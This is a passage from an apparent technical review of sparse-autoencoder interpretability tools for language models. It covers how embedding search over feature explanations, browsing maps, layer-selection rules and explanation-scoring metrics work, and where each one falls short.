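Suppose someone is looking for a feature about foxes, the animals, and types "fox". The table lists four explanations, each with an invented embedding of three numbers. The query "fox" has the embedding (2, 1, 2), and a longer query, "the fox, a wild animal", has (2, 2, 1).

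| Explanation | Embedding | Similarity to "fox" | Similarity to "the fox, a wild animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "references to Fox News" | (2, −1, 2) | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| "names of television channels" | (0, 0, 3) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| "wild animals such as foxes and wolves" | (3, 6, −2) | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| "farm animals and livestock" | (0, 3, 0) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

For the query "fox" and the explanation about foxes and wolves, the vectors have lengths 3 and 7, so the similarity is (6 + 6 − 4) / (3 × 7) = 0.38. That puts the right feature third, behind two features about television. A threshold of 0.5 or a top-2 rule would miss it, but a top-3 rule would include it. With the longer query, the right feature comes first, although the livestock feature now also passes the threshold.

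The example is modelled on Yan and colleagues' "fox" search. A single word gives the embedding model no context to distinguish the animal from the broadcaster. Yan and colleagues do not report trying a longer query. A longer query would have helped only if some feature's explanation mentioned the animal.

### Rewriting the query

In the ConceptViz demonstration, the user typed "plant" and GPT-4o suggested "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". More features had a high similarity to the new wording, so the user adopted it.

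Rewriting the query changes the ranking because the extra words change the query's vector, which is compared with each explanation. Here they moved it away from factories and towards farming. That resolves the ambiguity but also narrows the concept. An explanation about wildflowers or rainforest trees would probably match "plant" better than it matches a phrase about agriculture.

The rewrite also changes the style of the query. Many explanations are phrases such as "references to plants and plant-related topics", and a query that begins "words related to" is closer to them in form, whatever their topic. This resemblance may account for some of the rise in similarity, so a higher curve in the plot is weak evidence that a rewrite is better. Reading the first 20 explanations for each wording would be a more direct check and would also show which meanings the rewrite has dropped.

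A language model can also select features by reading their explanations, either after an embedding search or instead of one. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, selected features by embedding similarity, then optionally used a language model to rerank them by relevance to the query. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), a language model selected the feature descriptions that fitted a clinical query, without ranking them by similarity. A language model can distinguish "Fox News" from the animal when judging whether an explanation fits a query, which cosine similarity cannot do. But reading all 425,984 explanations would take millions of tokens per query, and reranking a shortlist cannot recover a feature that the embedding search left out.

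### What a similarity of 0.5 means

A similarity value depends on the embedding model and the wording of the query. Embedding models spread texts differently over the range from −1 to 1, so two loosely related phrases might score 0.2 with one model and 0.6 with another. In the toy example, the explanation about foxes and wolves scored 0.38 with one wording and 0.76 with another for the same intended concept.

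Published similarity thresholds are conventions. Yan and colleagues use a default of 0.5, which users can change, and report no check of how many features above it were relevant. When Jiang and colleagues looked for surprising correlations between features, they treated a similarity below 0.2 as a sign that two explanations were about different things. Users of another embedding model can't work out the right threshold from either number.

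Using one threshold for a long list of concepts also makes the concepts hard to compare. A common word like "dog" may have dozens of explanations that score above 0.5, while an academic subtopic may have none because explainers rarely use its technical name. This difference could come from the vocabulary of the explanations rather than the model's knowledge, and it affects any count of the concepts "found" in a layer.

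### Concepts that no explanation names

A search cannot find a feature whose explanation leaves out the concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), researchers looked for the single feature that best identified the positive examples in each of their datasets, then had GPT-4o explain it. For a dataset about Italy, the best was feature 50817, with an AUC of 0.989, which means it ranks a random Italian example above a random non-Italian one about 99% of the time. GPT-4o's explanation was "names of researchers and scientific authors", perhaps because the top-activating examples happened to contain many Italian scholars. Someone who searched for "Italy" would be unlikely to find this feature, and rewording the query without changing its subject would not help much.

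Explanations can also be related to a concept without naming it. Jiang and colleagues used 61,521 explained features of Llama 3.3 70B, from an SAE by the company Goodfire. They compared film descriptions across genres and model answers across tones, and found the features whose frequency differed most between the groups. GPT-5 then rated how well the explanations of the top five features matched the known difference, with 1 for the same, 0.5 for related and 0 for unrelated. The averages were 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some explanations named the difference, such as the "action" genre. But for answers in an "organized" tone, one of the top features had the explanation "Q/A transition points in educational content". A search for "organized tone" would probably rank that feature low, even though it tracked the organized answers.

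Some features have no explanation to search. Goodfire's SAE has 65,536 features, but Jiang and colleagues found about 4,000 fewer explanations than that. They suggest the gap may exist because Goodfire removed many features related to harmful content. If so, a safety researcher who searched these explanations for a dangerous topic and found nothing could wrongly conclude that the model has no feature for it.

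### Maps for browsing

A search requires the user to know what to look for. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) argues that this makes search a poor way to discover rare features or families of related ones. The usual alternative is a map that draws each feature as a point, with similar features close together.

ConceptViz makes its map with UMAP, a method that reduces long vectors to two coordinates. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours (here 15), with stronger links for closer ones. It then arranges the points on a plane so that linked points are close together and unlinked ones are further apart. To label regions of the map, Li and colleagues group the features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, depending on how far the user has zoomed in, and show words typical of each cluster's explanations. To find these words, they multiply a word's frequency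 within a cluster by the logarithm of the total number of clusters divided by the number that contain the word. At the 30-cluster level, a word that occurs in every cluster gets a weight of log(30/30) = 0, so it never becomes a label.

No flat map can preserve all the distances. On a plane, at most three points can be equally far from one another, whereas a space with 3,072 dimensions can hold 3,073 such points. UMAP therefore has to separate some neighbours and push together some points that are not close. Yan and colleagues show two features about music albums that are nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP view distorts how close they are. A participant in Li and colleagues' user study noticed that features matching the query were sometimes mixed with non-matching ones on the map.

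Yan and colleagues added a second view, called ball mapper, which represents the features as a network. It picks some features as centres and draws a ball of a fixed radius around each, so that every feature falls inside at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature. Because the balls are drawn in the original space, features in the same node really are close. But the network depends on the radius, which the tool by default estimates from the distances between features and then shrinks in steps of 10% until no node holds more than five features. A larger radius would merge nodes and a smaller one would cut links, so a path that Yan and colleagues trace from computer science to mathematics might be shorter, longer or broken at another radius. The two views can also group the same features differently. In the middle layers, UMAP showed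 the THINGSplus features in two large clusters, while ball mapper showed several smaller ones.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler's Concept Explorer has a map with several levels of detail. Their method, HUMAP, links neighbouring points as UMAP does, then simulates random walks along the links. The points visited most often become landmarks, which form the next, coarser level. Each landmark represents a region of points below it, and a user can select a landmark to redraw only its region. The demonstration uses 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small open model. When the user opened one landmark for symbols and markers, its 20 features separated into programming symbols, placeholders and list separators.

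ConceptViz and Concept Explorer place features on their maps by the embeddings of their explanations. Yan and colleagues use the explanations only to select features, then place them by the features' own SAE vectors. Two features with the same explanation will therefore occupy the same spot in ConceptViz and Concept Explorer even if they activate on different texts, but they will be close on Yan and colleagues' map only if their vectors are similar.

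A map of explanations therefore also reproduces the explainer's mistakes. The Italy feature, for example, would probably appear among features about scientists. Concept Explorer may have a similar problem. Its pipeline put double angle brackets around the activating tokens before showing the passages to GPT5-mini, and several explanations in the symbols cluster treat those brackets as part of the original text. One describes commands "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". At least some of these features may be in that cluster because of the prompt's formatting. Marcílio-Jr and Eler also suggest treating isolated points as candidates for rare concepts, but a point on their map is isolated only because its explanation is worded unlike the others.

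A map of the features' vectors can provide a hint that their explanations do not. In Yan and colleagues' ball mapper view, the nearest neighbour of the feature retrieved for "fox" was one retrieved for "wolf", which would be odd if the "fox" feature concerned only a television network. The feature may respond to the word "fox" in general, and its explanation may cover only one use of the word. But "Wolf" is also a name that appears in the news, which could explain why the two features are close. Running sentences about foxes through the model would show whether the feature also responds to the animal.

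### Evidence that the search finds the right features

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz with 12 undergraduate and master's students in computer science who had all taken part in research on language models and had some understanding of SAEs. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the one feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their choice. They then rated ten statements about the tool from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 for "It is easy to learn the system" to 4.67 for the overall workflow and for willingness to use the tool again. The statement about building and refining queries averaged 4.50.

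These ratings measure satisfaction, not whether the participants found the right features. The "negative emotions" task could have given some evidence of that, since everyone was looking for the same thing, but Li and colleagues do not report which features the participants chose or whether they agreed. They also did not compare the tool with another, such as Neuronpedia's plain search.

No published study appears to have tested explanation search on a language model against a list of features already known to be correct. Jiang and colleagues came closest, but they scored the texts that the features helped to find. They assembled six collections of 10,000 texts each and wrote 30 to 50 queries per collection about properties such as tone or reasoning style. For each query, they selected the features whose explanations were most similar to it, ranked the texts by a weighted sum of those features'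 activations, and had a language model judge which texts were relevant. The method generally matched or outperformed the alternatives, including comparing the query's embedding directly with those of the texts. For "model stuck in repetitive loop", the embedding comparison returned a text about loops, while the SAE method returned a text that repeated itself. The right feature was easy to find because its explanation, "model is stuck in repetitive output loop", was nearly the same as the query.

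This is indirect evidence that explanation search often finds useful features, but it is not enough to determine how many of the selected features were wrong, because a few good ones can rank texts well even when the rest contribute little. Results were slightly worse without the reranking step, so similarity alone accounted for most of the performance. When Jiang and colleagues used two particular text collections to write new explanations for all the features, retrieval improved on texts similar to those collections. The features had not changed, so the original explanations must have been limiting the search.

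Work on image models suggests what a direct test would involve. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared features with concepts that people had marked in images. Matching a concept to a group of features consistently worked better than matching it to a single one, so an answer key may need to list several features per concept. The same difficulty arises in language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Templeton and colleagues searched for features in Claude 3 Sonnet mainly with prompts and used explanations to interpret the results. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features included one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for the names of famous landmarks. Which of these is correct depends on what the person searching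 wanted.

Which features count as correct matches also depends on what they are for. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, distinguishes describing a given feature from finding features for a given concept, and argues that the second should be judged by whether the chosen features can add the concept to an output or remove it. His method for image models selects features by their activations, without using explanations, and he tests the selected features on 20 kinds of object. A feature that detects a concept well may fail such a test, as Arad and colleagues' "primary" feature would, so anyone writing an answer key for explanation search would have to specify whether it lists features that detect the concept or features that produce it.

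## How a layer is chosen for a concept

A search across all of Gemma-2-2b's SAEs usually returns features from many layers. Someone who wants only the best match can ignore which layer it came from. But a researcher who wants to browse related features together has to open one SAE, and each SAE covers one layer. Steering also happens at a particular layer, and some researchers simply want to know where the model represents a concept. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), or *Route SAE*, was partly a response to the difficulty of working out which SAE is relevant to a given characteristic. Li and colleagues observed that without guidance, people try dozens of SAEs one after another. ConceptViz instead ranks the layers by how many matching explanations each one has.

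### The average-rank rule

ConceptViz sorts all 425,984 explanations by their similarity to the query and looks at the closest 10, 100 and 1,000. For each of these cut-offs, it counts how many features each layer's SAE supplies and ranks the layers by that count, with rank 1 for the highest. It then averages the three ranks:

AvgRank = (rank in top 10 + rank in top 100 + rank in top 1,000) / 3

The layer with the lowest average ranks first. Li and colleagues use several cut-offs because the closest 10 features capture specific matches and the closest 1,000 capture broader relationships. The invented example below ranks three layers.

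| Layer | In top 10 | In top 100 | In top 1,000 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (rank 1) | 12 (rank 3) | 60 (rank 3) | 7 / 3 = 2.33 |
| B | 3 (rank 2) | 20 (rank 1) | 90 (rank 2) | 5 / 3 = 1.67 |
| C | 1 (rank 3) | 15 (rank 2) | 110 (rank 1) | 6 / 3 = 2.00 |

Layer B wins, although it leads only in the top 100. The ranks don't reflect the size of each lead, so A's lead of one feature in the top 10 counts as much as C's lead of 20 in the top 1,000. Small changes among the closest matches can therefore change the result. If B's features in 9th and 10th place swapped positions with C's in 11th and 12th, B would have one feature in the top 10 and C would have three, while the top 100 and top 1,000 would contain the same features as before. C would then win with an average rank of 1.67, against 2.00 for B. A slightly different wording of the query could easily cause such a swap.

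The top 10 features can come from at most 10 of the 26 layers, so at least 16 layers tie with none. Li and colleagues do not specify how to rank tied layers. If 16 layers tie, ranking them all 11th instead of 26th improves their average ranks by 5, which could decide whether a layer with many broad matches but no close ones can be chosen.

### The chance baseline

If each of the 1,000 closest features landed in one of the 26 layers at random, the layers would average about 38 features each, with a standard deviation of about 6, and the highest count would typically be around 50. A layer with 50 features could therefore easily lead by chance, but the 90 and 110 in the example are well above what chance would produce.

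If the top 10 features were placed in layers at random, each layer would have 0.4 of them on average, and at least one layer would have two or more about 86% of the time. Leading this count with two features therefore means very little.

These figures probably understate how much the counts vary by chance, because they are calculated as if the features were independent. Neighbouring layers often contain similar features with similar explanations, so matches tend to come in groups. Like any top-K search, the rule always returns a result, so it picks a layer even for a concept that no explanation mentions.

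### What the rule measures

The rule counts the explanations at a layer that resemble the query. It doesn't use activations, so it can't measure how strongly the layer represents the concept or how useful its features are. For example, it can choose a layer with 30 explanations loosely related to plants over a layer with one excellent plant detector.

Differences in explanation quality can also change the result. Suppose two layers each have 40 features that respond to plants, but the explainer mentions plants in 30 explanations at one layer and 15 at the other. The first layer would seem to have twice as many plant features. Quality may well differ between layers, and a study of Serbian text, discussed later, found that reliability changed with depth.

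Explanations can vary a lot from layer to layer even when the features hardly change. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) traces a "panic" feature through the first six layers of GPT-2 small. Each version's activations had a correlation of at least 0.96 with those of a feature in the next layer, but GPT-3.5 explained every version differently.

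| Layer | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 0 | Terms related to panic and anxiety |
| 1 | Phrases related to feelings of intense fear or alarm |
| 2 | instances of the word "panic" |
| 3 | Words related to feelings of fear or distress |
| 4 | Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis |
| 5 | Words related to the concept of panic |

A search for "panic" would probably rank the features at layers 0, 2 and 5 above the other three, because their explanations contain the word. The average-rank rule would then favour those layers because of how the explanations are worded, not because of any difference in the model. Balcells and colleagues also used mismatched explanations of similar features to find errors. GPT-3.5 had explained a feature at layer 0 as "words related to padding or cushioning" and a very similar feature at layer 1 as words for objects with flat surfaces. The layer 0 feature responds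 to the words "pad" and "pads".

Duplicated features can also affect which layer is chosen. If one layer's SAE has 12 features for kinds of plants, such as trees, flowers and crops, and another layer's SAE covers plants with two broad features, the first layer supplies six times as many matches. This difference can come from how each SAE divides the concept, so the model may represent plants equally well at both layers.

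One-word queries may also favour early layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied features that activate on a single word and its variants. In GPT-2 small, 91% of these features were at layer 0, while in the Gemma models they were spread over layers 0 to 4. For 64% of the GPT-2 features, the explanation contained the word itself, compared with 8% for other features. A one-word query will tend to match such explanations closely.

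This may be why the matches for "plant" in the ConceptViz demonstration were concentrated in the earlier layers, which led the user to layer 4 and its feature for the word. But single-token features are rare under Cho and colleagues' strict definition. In Gemma-2-2b, their number equals about 0.5% of one layer's features. They could determine the top 10 matches for a query but would have little effect on the top 1,000.

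### Features across layers

Yan and colleagues studied how the features for whole lists of concepts change across the layers of Gemma-2-2b. Their SAE Semantic Explorer shows a bar chart of how many concepts it found at each layer, and clicking a bar opens a map of that layer's matching features. In the UMAP plots, features for THINGSplus objects formed one dense group in the early layers, split into two large clusters in the middle layers, and recombined into a more integrated structure in the deep layers. Features for food and electronic devices were mixed together at layer 0 but formed clearer groups at layer 25. Features for academic subjects changed less with depth, and the researchers think this is because those concepts are more abstract.

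They interpret the pattern for objects as a progression from broad representations to specialised ones, which the model later combines. They base this on the shapes of the maps and do not measure how separate the groups are. Each map also contains only the features the explanation search found at that layer, so some of the change could come from the search selecting different kinds of features at different layers.

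Comparing the features directly avoids this problem. Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and correlated the activations of features in adjacent layers. They counted a feature as passed through if its correlation with a feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. By this standard, more than half of the features at each layer appeared or disappeared, rising to 80% in the later layers. They chose the threshold by judging whether pairs of GPT-3.5 explanations seemed equivalent, so errors in the explanations could have affected it.

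Some features became more specialised with depth. One at layer 2 activated on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related feature at layer 4 activated mainly on evidence in court. A search for "court evidence" should therefore favour the layer 4 feature. The most specific match for a concept can be in a later layer than the first feature that detects it.

Cho and colleagues found much more continuity, even in the same GPT-2 SAEs, because they used a looser test. They counted two features as a match if the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.3, which allows an angle of up to about 73 degrees. After the first two transitions between layers, 60 to 70% of GPT-2's features persisted. In Gemma-2-2b, 83% of the features at layer 0 had no match at layer 1, and 52% of those at layer 1 had none at layer 2. In later layers, fewer than 5% had no match.

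These results suggest that choosing between layers 0 and 10 of Gemma-2-2b matters far more than choosing between layers 14 and 15. In the later layers, nearly every feature has a related one in an adjacent layer, so a small difference between adjacent layers in the average-rank list is weak evidence of a real difference. The related features are not necessarily identical, however. Cho and colleagues also compared the subspaces spanned by the 50 main directions along which each layer's decoder directions vary, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The average for adjacent layers was 0.51 in Gemma-2-2b from layer 5 onwards, and 0.92 in GPT-2.

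Matching features can also have different explanations. For the most persistent pairs in Gemma-2-2b, the average similarity between the two explanations was 0.61, compared with 0.32 for Cho and colleagues' baseline pairs. Even closely related features can therefore get different scores in a search.

Not all SAEs show this continuity. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that in models trained on gene activity in single cells, only 2 to 3% of features matched one in the adjacent layer.

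When features recur across layers, training a separate SAE for each layer means learning many of them repeatedly. A crosscoder, a kind of SAE that covers several layers at once, can represent a shared feature with a single entry. The feature would then be counted once instead of once per layer, but anyone steering the model would still have to decide where to intervene.

### Choosing a layer by its activations

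Researchers can also choose a layer without using feature explanations. They collect texts with and without the concept and run them through the model. For each layer, they train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two groups using that layer's activations. They then choose the layer whose probe makes the fewest errors on new texts. A later section covers how to use such texts to select individual features.

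A probe tests what the model's activations contain, but its result depends on the texts used. If every passage about plants comes from a gardening website, the probe may learn to recognise the website's style instead of the topic. The residual stream also carries information forward, so a concept that is easy to detect at one layer may remain so at the next, and probes at several layers may do about equally well.

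The best layer can also depend on whether the probe reads the raw activations or the SAE's features. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compared the two for linguistic properties such as syntax. In the early layers of Llama-3.2-1B, probes did better with SAE features than with the raw activations of the feed-forward blocks, but this advantage shrank with depth until the raw activations caught up. In Gemma-2-2b, the raw activations were consistently better for syntax. Someone who intends to use SAE features should therefore train the probe on those features, since the layer with the most informative raw activations may not have the most informative features.

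Even a layer that separates the texts well may be a poor place to change the model's output. Baker's method for image models uses probes to select features but has no rule for choosing a layer, and he lists finding one as a next step. He compared several blocks of the model by how well the selected features removed a concept without damaging other objects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.83 at one block and 0.69 at another. At both blocks, he kept the smallest set of features, up to 64, that came close to the accuracy of all the block's features together. Because he compared each set only with the other features in its own block, the two blocks may not have separated the concepts equally well.

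Different measures of a feature's effect can also favour different layers. Cho and colleagues switched off single-token features in Gemma-2-2b and measured how much the logit of the token each one detects fell. The average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. But switching off early features disrupted the intermediate layers about seven times as much as switching off late ones. An early layer could therefore be good for studying how the model processes a word but not for directly changing whether it writes that word.

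No published study appears to have tested whether the average-rank rule and probes choose the same layers. The evidence for the rule consists of two demonstrations and Li and colleagues' user study. In the demonstrations, users chose layer 4 for plants and layer 11 for superheroes. In the user study, participants rated the layer view 4.58 out of 5 on average for helping them find relevant SAEs. A direct test would rank all 26 layers by both methods for a large set of concepts and measure how well the rankings agree. It would also need to compare the chosen features, because two methods can choose the same layer but different features within it.

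## How explanations are scored

Paulo and colleagues score an explanation by treating it as a classifier. They give it to another language model, the judge, which uses it to predict where the feature activates in new texts. The score measures how well the judge's predictions match the recorded activations. It depends heavily on which texts the judge classifies, and especially on how researchers choose the texts that don't activate the feature.

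### Simulation

Bills and colleagues devised the first such score in 2023, for the neurons of GPT-2. Their judge reads the explanation and a passage, then predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the predicted activations p:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

The sums run over all the tokens, and ā and p̄ are the averages. If a feature activates on one token in a ten-token passage and the judge predicts activation on that token alone, r is 1, whatever strength it predicts. If the judge also predicts the same activation on one wrong token, r falls to 0.67.

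In the usual version, some passages are top-activating examples and the rest are a random sample of the corpus. Paulo and colleagues explain that this keeps the test affordable but introduces a bias. EleutherAI gives the example of its feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation were "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, a judge could predict activation on every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

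Simulation also takes a lot of compute. To score one feature on 100 passages, a judge that predicts token by token has to process almost 500,000 tokens, compared with 17,000 for detection, a simpler test. Bills and colleagues also had a version that uses less compute by obtaining all the predictions at once, but it requires the probabilities the judge assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which the providers of the leading closed models do not supply.

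### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the judge reads the explanation and a few short texts, then marks each text 1 if it predicts that the feature activates anywhere in it and 0 if not. EleutherAI used 70 texts per feature. It divided the activating texts into ten equal groups (deciles) by activation strength and took five from each, then added 20 random texts on which the feature was inactive. The judge saw five texts at a time, in mixed order. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts.

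EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating texts that the judge accepts and the share of other texts that it rejects. A judge that accepts 35 of the 50 activating texts (0.70) and rejects 18 of the 20 others (0.90) scores 0.80. Random guessing scores 0.50 on average.

Fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies the right tokens, which detection does not. The judge sees texts with some tokens marked by double angle brackets and decides whether those tokens fit the explanation. EleutherAI took seven activating texts from each decile. It marked the tokens on which the feature had activated in five of them, and random tokens on which it had not activated in the other two.

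A feature from layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. Its explanation describes verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. When "is needed" was in brackets, the judge could confirm that the verb fit the explanation. Without the brackets, it had little evidence of whether a passage activated the feature, because most English passages contain such a verb.

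EleutherAI found that the judge in its fuzzing test, Llama 3 70B, did well on correctly marked texts but almost completely failed to recognise incorrectly marked ones. Plain accuracy would hide this failure, because a judge that accepts every marking is right 71% of the time on a test with 50 correct and 20 incorrect markings. The same judge would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%, which would reveal the problem.

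### Surprisal, embedding and intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues introduced three further scores that don't ask the judge for a verdict. Surprisal scoring measures whether an explanation makes a text easier to predict. The judge is a language model without chat training, and it computes the probability of the text twice: once after the explanation z, and once after the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences", z₀. The value of the explanation for text x is

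log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

An explanation about banking should raise the probability of a sentence about bank branches more than the probability of one about football. The score is the AUC, which here is the probability that the increase is larger for a random activating text than for a random non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.50.

Embedding scoring uses the explanation as a search query and ranks texts by their embedding similarity to it. The score is again the AUC. Scoring 100,000 features this way cost about $50, compared with $588 for detection with a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge. An embedding model with 7 billion parameters did not score significantly better than one with 400 million.

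Intervention scoring tests explanations of what a feature does to the output. An explainer first reads which tokens become more probable when the researchers amplify the feature, and summarises them in a phrase. The model then continues a set of new prompts with and without the amplification, by up to eight tokens each. The judge reads each text and assigns a probability to the explanation as a description of what the text has too much of, for example "fruits and vegetables":

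score = average log p(explanation | amplified text) − average log p(explanation | ordinary text)

Amplifying any feature strongly enough can make the model's output so uniform that it is trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, which they measure by how much the amplification shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features whose effects were easier to describe tended to have slightly worse explanations of their inputs. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score is 0.60. Discarding features with low detection scores risks losing some that would be useful for steering.

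### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues computed all the scores except intervention for the same 800 explanations. The table shows Spearman correlations, where 1 means two scores rank the explanations in the same order and 0 means the rankings have no relation. The last column compares each score with human ratings of a separate set of 81 explanations.

| Score | With fuzzing | With detection | With simulation | With human ratings |
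|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | – | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.73 | – | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | – | 0.60 |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing and simulation agree because both depend on finding the right tokens. Embedding and surprisal evaluate whole texts, so they agree better with detection and best with each other (0.79).

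Scoring methods can disagree sharply about the same explanation. One explanation, about web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the judge could easily recognise a marked web address, but in simulation it had to predict which parts of the address activate the feature. Another feature activates on connecting words such as "plus". Its explanation scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence that contains "plus" is usually about something else, and its embedding reflects that subject.

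The human ratings are also biased. People read an explanation next to a text and chose one of four grades, from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". The top grade refers to tokens, so it favours fuzzing and simulation. The wording also suggests that raters saw only texts on which the feature activates. If so, they could not tell when an explanation was too broad.

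### What a typical score means

Paulo and colleagues scored automatic explanations of features from SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer in Gemma 2 9B. The median score was 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Explanations assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both. Human-written explanations scored 0.74 and 0.75, so a better explainer might not raise the scores much.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same medians for features that are active mainly in one language, 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. A score of 0.75 is halfway between guessing and a perfect result, but it can reflect different errors. A judge might accept 60% of the activating texts and 10% of the others, in which case the explanation is probably too narrow. A judge who accepts 90% and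 40% gets the same score, but the explanation is probably too broad.

Andrylie and colleagues also report an average precision of 0.85 and an average recall of 0.64, which points to the first pattern. The judge was usually right when it labeled a feature active, but it missed about a third of the texts or tokens that activated the feature. The researchers conclude that most of the explanations are faithful. Yet two of the explanations they print, both for features specific to English, don't mention English. These explanations describe fragments of conversation and the structural elements of formal writing, so a search for "English" could easily miss both features.

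### The base-rate problem

A precision of 0.85 on a test with many activating texts does not carry over to ordinary text, where most features are rarely active. Let a be the share of activating texts that the judge accepts, b the share of other texts that it accepts, and π the share of all texts that activate the feature, known as the base rate. Then

precision = aπ / (aπ + b(1 − π))

A judge that accepts 90% of activating texts (a = 0.90) and 10% of other texts (b = 0.10) does well on a balanced test. With 1,000 texts of each kind, it accepts 900 activating texts and 100 others, so its precision is 900 / 1,000, or 90%. If the feature instead activates on one text in a thousand, then 100 of every 100,000 texts activate it. The judge accepts 90 of those and 9,990 of the other 99,900, so its precision is 90 / 10,080, or about 0.9%.

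Such base rates are realistic. According to Paulo and colleagues, most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data. The rate is higher for longer texts, since a feature that activates on one token in a thousand could appear in up to 3% of 32-token passages. Even at 3%, this judge's precision would be at most about 0.23.

Some of the 9,990 wrongly accepted texts may fit the explanation without activating the feature, which means the explanation is too broad, while others may have been accepted because the judge mistakenly thought they fit. Recall doesn't change with the base rate, because it is based only on activating texts. A balanced test can therefore show how much of a feature's activity an explanation covers, but not how often the feature will activate on ordinary text that fits the explanation.

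More non-activating texts would help, but a test would need a great many. To reach a precision of just 0.50 at a base rate of one in a thousand, the judge in the example could accept no more than about one in 1,100 non-activating texts. A sample of 100 is far too small to confirm that, because the judge could reject all 100 and still have a true error rate as high as 3% on such texts.

Plain accuracy on a natural mix of texts doesn't solve the problem either. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) warns that mean classification accuracy can mislead because features are inactive far more often than active. If a feature is active in one of every thousand examples, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right 99.9% of the time.

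### Random and similar negatives

The non-activating texts in a test, called negatives, are usually a random sample, and random texts are easy to reject. In the "stop" example, the explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but the test can show this only if a negative contains "stop". If one passage in 500 contains the word, the chance that at least one of 20 random negatives contains it is 4%, and with 100 negatives it is 18%. When no negative contains the word, the broad explanation can score as well as the correct one.

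An explanation that is too narrow, such as "'stop' after 'don't'", loses points on every activating text that contains "won't". One that is too broad loses almost no points when the negatives are chosen at random. Picking the highest-scoring of several explanations therefore tends to favor broad ones.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) find that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and don't account for features with several meanings. They use similarity to select negative examples that are close to being positives. For the "stop" feature, one such example would be a sentence about a bus stop, which the broad explanation fails to exclude but the correct one rules out. They report that this test exposed biases in existing methods.

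Ma and colleagues also replace the single phrase with a structured explanation made up of components. For the "plant" feature that ConceptViz found, one component could cover vegetation and another factories, where a single phrase would cover only vegetation or be vague. Their explainer refines the explanation step by step and arranges the candidates as a tree. They report that both the structured format and the tree-based explainer improved explanation quality.

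To find near misses, EleutherAI looked for features with decoder directions similar to that of the feature being explained, and used the texts that activate them as counterexamples. Some of those texts may also activate the feature being explained, and EleutherAI acknowledged that its approach did not fully account for this. A later section discusses using neighbouring features to test whether an explanation fits only one of them.

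Scores from tests that use similar negatives do not estimate an explanation's precision on ordinary text, where such negatives are much less common. The scores also depend on how similar the negatives are, so two studies that choose negatives differently can get different scores for the same explanation.

In generation scoring, a model reads the explanation and writes ten texts that should activate the feature, and the score is the number that do. The method uses no negatives. When EleutherAI tried it on 300 explanations of GPT-2 features, a significant fraction produced no activating texts, either because the explanations left out some necessary context or because the model wrote poor examples. Like scoring with random negatives, generation scoring can give an overly broad explanation a high score. For example, if a feature that activates on "don't stop" is explained as "the word 'stop'",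 the model might happen to write only sentences containing "don't stop", and the explanation would get a perfect score.

### Metrics that fail basic checks

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) asked whether the formulas behind such scores can distinguish a correct explanation from one that is too broad or too narrow. They illustrate the problem with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that activates on pets. One metric, intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of images that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these.

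| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
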